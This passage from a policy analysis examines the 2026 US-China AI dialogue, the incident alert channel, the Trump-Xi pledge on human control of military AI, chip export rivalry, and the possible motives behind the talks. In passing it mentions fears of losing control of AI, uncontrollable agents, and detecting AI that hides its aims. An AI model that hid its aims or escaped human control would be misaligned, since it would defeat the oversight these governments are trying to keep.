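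Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the remarks the Treasury released gave no start date for the channel and no explanation of how officials would handle an alert.

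Bessent gave two reasons for the dialogue: to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The first is closer to the argument from self-interest, though those risks include much more than loss of control. A state could want to prevent misunderstandings even if it did not fear losing control of AI.

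Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi made his appeal to keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

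In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement in two ways. He first says people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. An AI-guided drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but might comply with the second if a general had approved the wider operation. Without a written text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version, if either, the leaders accepted.

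Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he explained (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin. At the September summit, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

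It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue session due by the end of November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Reports by KJZZ, The Straits Times and VOA describe what Trump and Xi discussed but mention no separate session led by Bessent and He. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised session.

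### Competition alongside cooperation

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said few Chinese buyers were ordering the H200 chips that Nvidia could still sell them. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument for racing, based on fear of China's AI, is in tension with his case for cooperation.

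Trump did not agree to slow development either. In Shenzhen he had rejected global regulation, and on 20 November he promised to keep building data centres in the United States. ChinaTechNews.com points out in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that Bessent's account of the dialogue also contained no commitment to slow down.

Chinese leaders have been suspicious of calls for restraint too. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in September, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would help America. A few weeks later the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a warning channel, neither of which would slow AI development.

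### Shared fear or a limit to cooperation

Advocates of cooperation can read this record as slow progress. Chinese officials dismissed loss of control as an academic concern in 2024, but Xi mentioned it himself in 2026. The Trump administration first ignored the dialogue and later led it. After the September agreement, Bessent suggested that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The first agreement was also the kind we would expect from rivals acting out of enlightened self-interest.

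Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is less hopeful. He said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reports. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

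Some figures support McGuire's description of the race. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which compared leading models in an online contest where users choose the better of two answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means users would prefer the American model's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they were catching up. But popularity with users is a poor measure of whether a model can conduct AI research or take over a computer network, and Remler's account suggests that some Chinese developers think they are much further behind.

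So far, McGuire's reading and the hopeful one are compatible. A shared fear may have produced the September agreement, and rivalry may still prevent anything more demanding. The promises made in Shenzhen do not settle whether it will, because neither government has yet given up anything valuable to keep them.

The main motive for the talks may have been fear of misuse rather than fear of losing control of AI. Mythos frightened officials because it could help hackers, including ones working for neither government. Bessent's possible topics included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to people outside governments, and in September Xi spoke of guarding against "misuse or malicious use". The two governments could share that fear even if each was confident that it could control its own AI.

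Fear of an accidental war is another possible motive. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the talks in New York, and Huxiu suggests a connection. But the two governments had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the story appeared, although American officials may have known about the incident by then. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel. The September summit also accelerated work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which fits a wish to avoid accidental conflict.

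The leaders may also have wanted something to announce. A dialogue on AI requires little of either government and helps show that relations are stable. Trump also had domestic reasons, since technical outages were spreading in the United States and voters from both parties had opposed unlimited data centre construction in the midterm elections. Putting trade officials in charge fits this explanation, though the Treasury also has reason to worry about attacks on banks.

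These motives probably all played some part, but they lead to different expectations about what the governments will do next.

| Main motive | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | The governments report accidents inside laboratories and compare ways to detect AI that hides its aims |
| Fear of misuse by others | They share tests for hacking and biological capabilities and try to keep models from criminals |
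| Fear of accidental war | They explain suspicious incidents quickly and bring military officers into the channel |
| Summit politics | They announce new steps at leaders' meetings but do little technical work between them |
| A laggard's wish to slow the leader | China presses for limits while it is behind and loses interest as it catches up |

A voluntary report of an embarrassing accident would be especially informative if it came during a trade dispute and the other government could not have discovered the accident itself, because summit politics would not easily explain such a report. If the accident had also harmed nobody outside the laboratory and involved no hacker, fear of misuse or of accidental war would not explain the report well either.

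If another model causes as much alarm as Mythos did, the governments' response will be a harder test of McGuire's view. He will look right about the limit if they respond only with more meetings and warnings, but wrong if they accept restrictions that slow their own best laboratories, with inspections to check compliance. Trump and Xi could put their guardrails in writing as early as the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.
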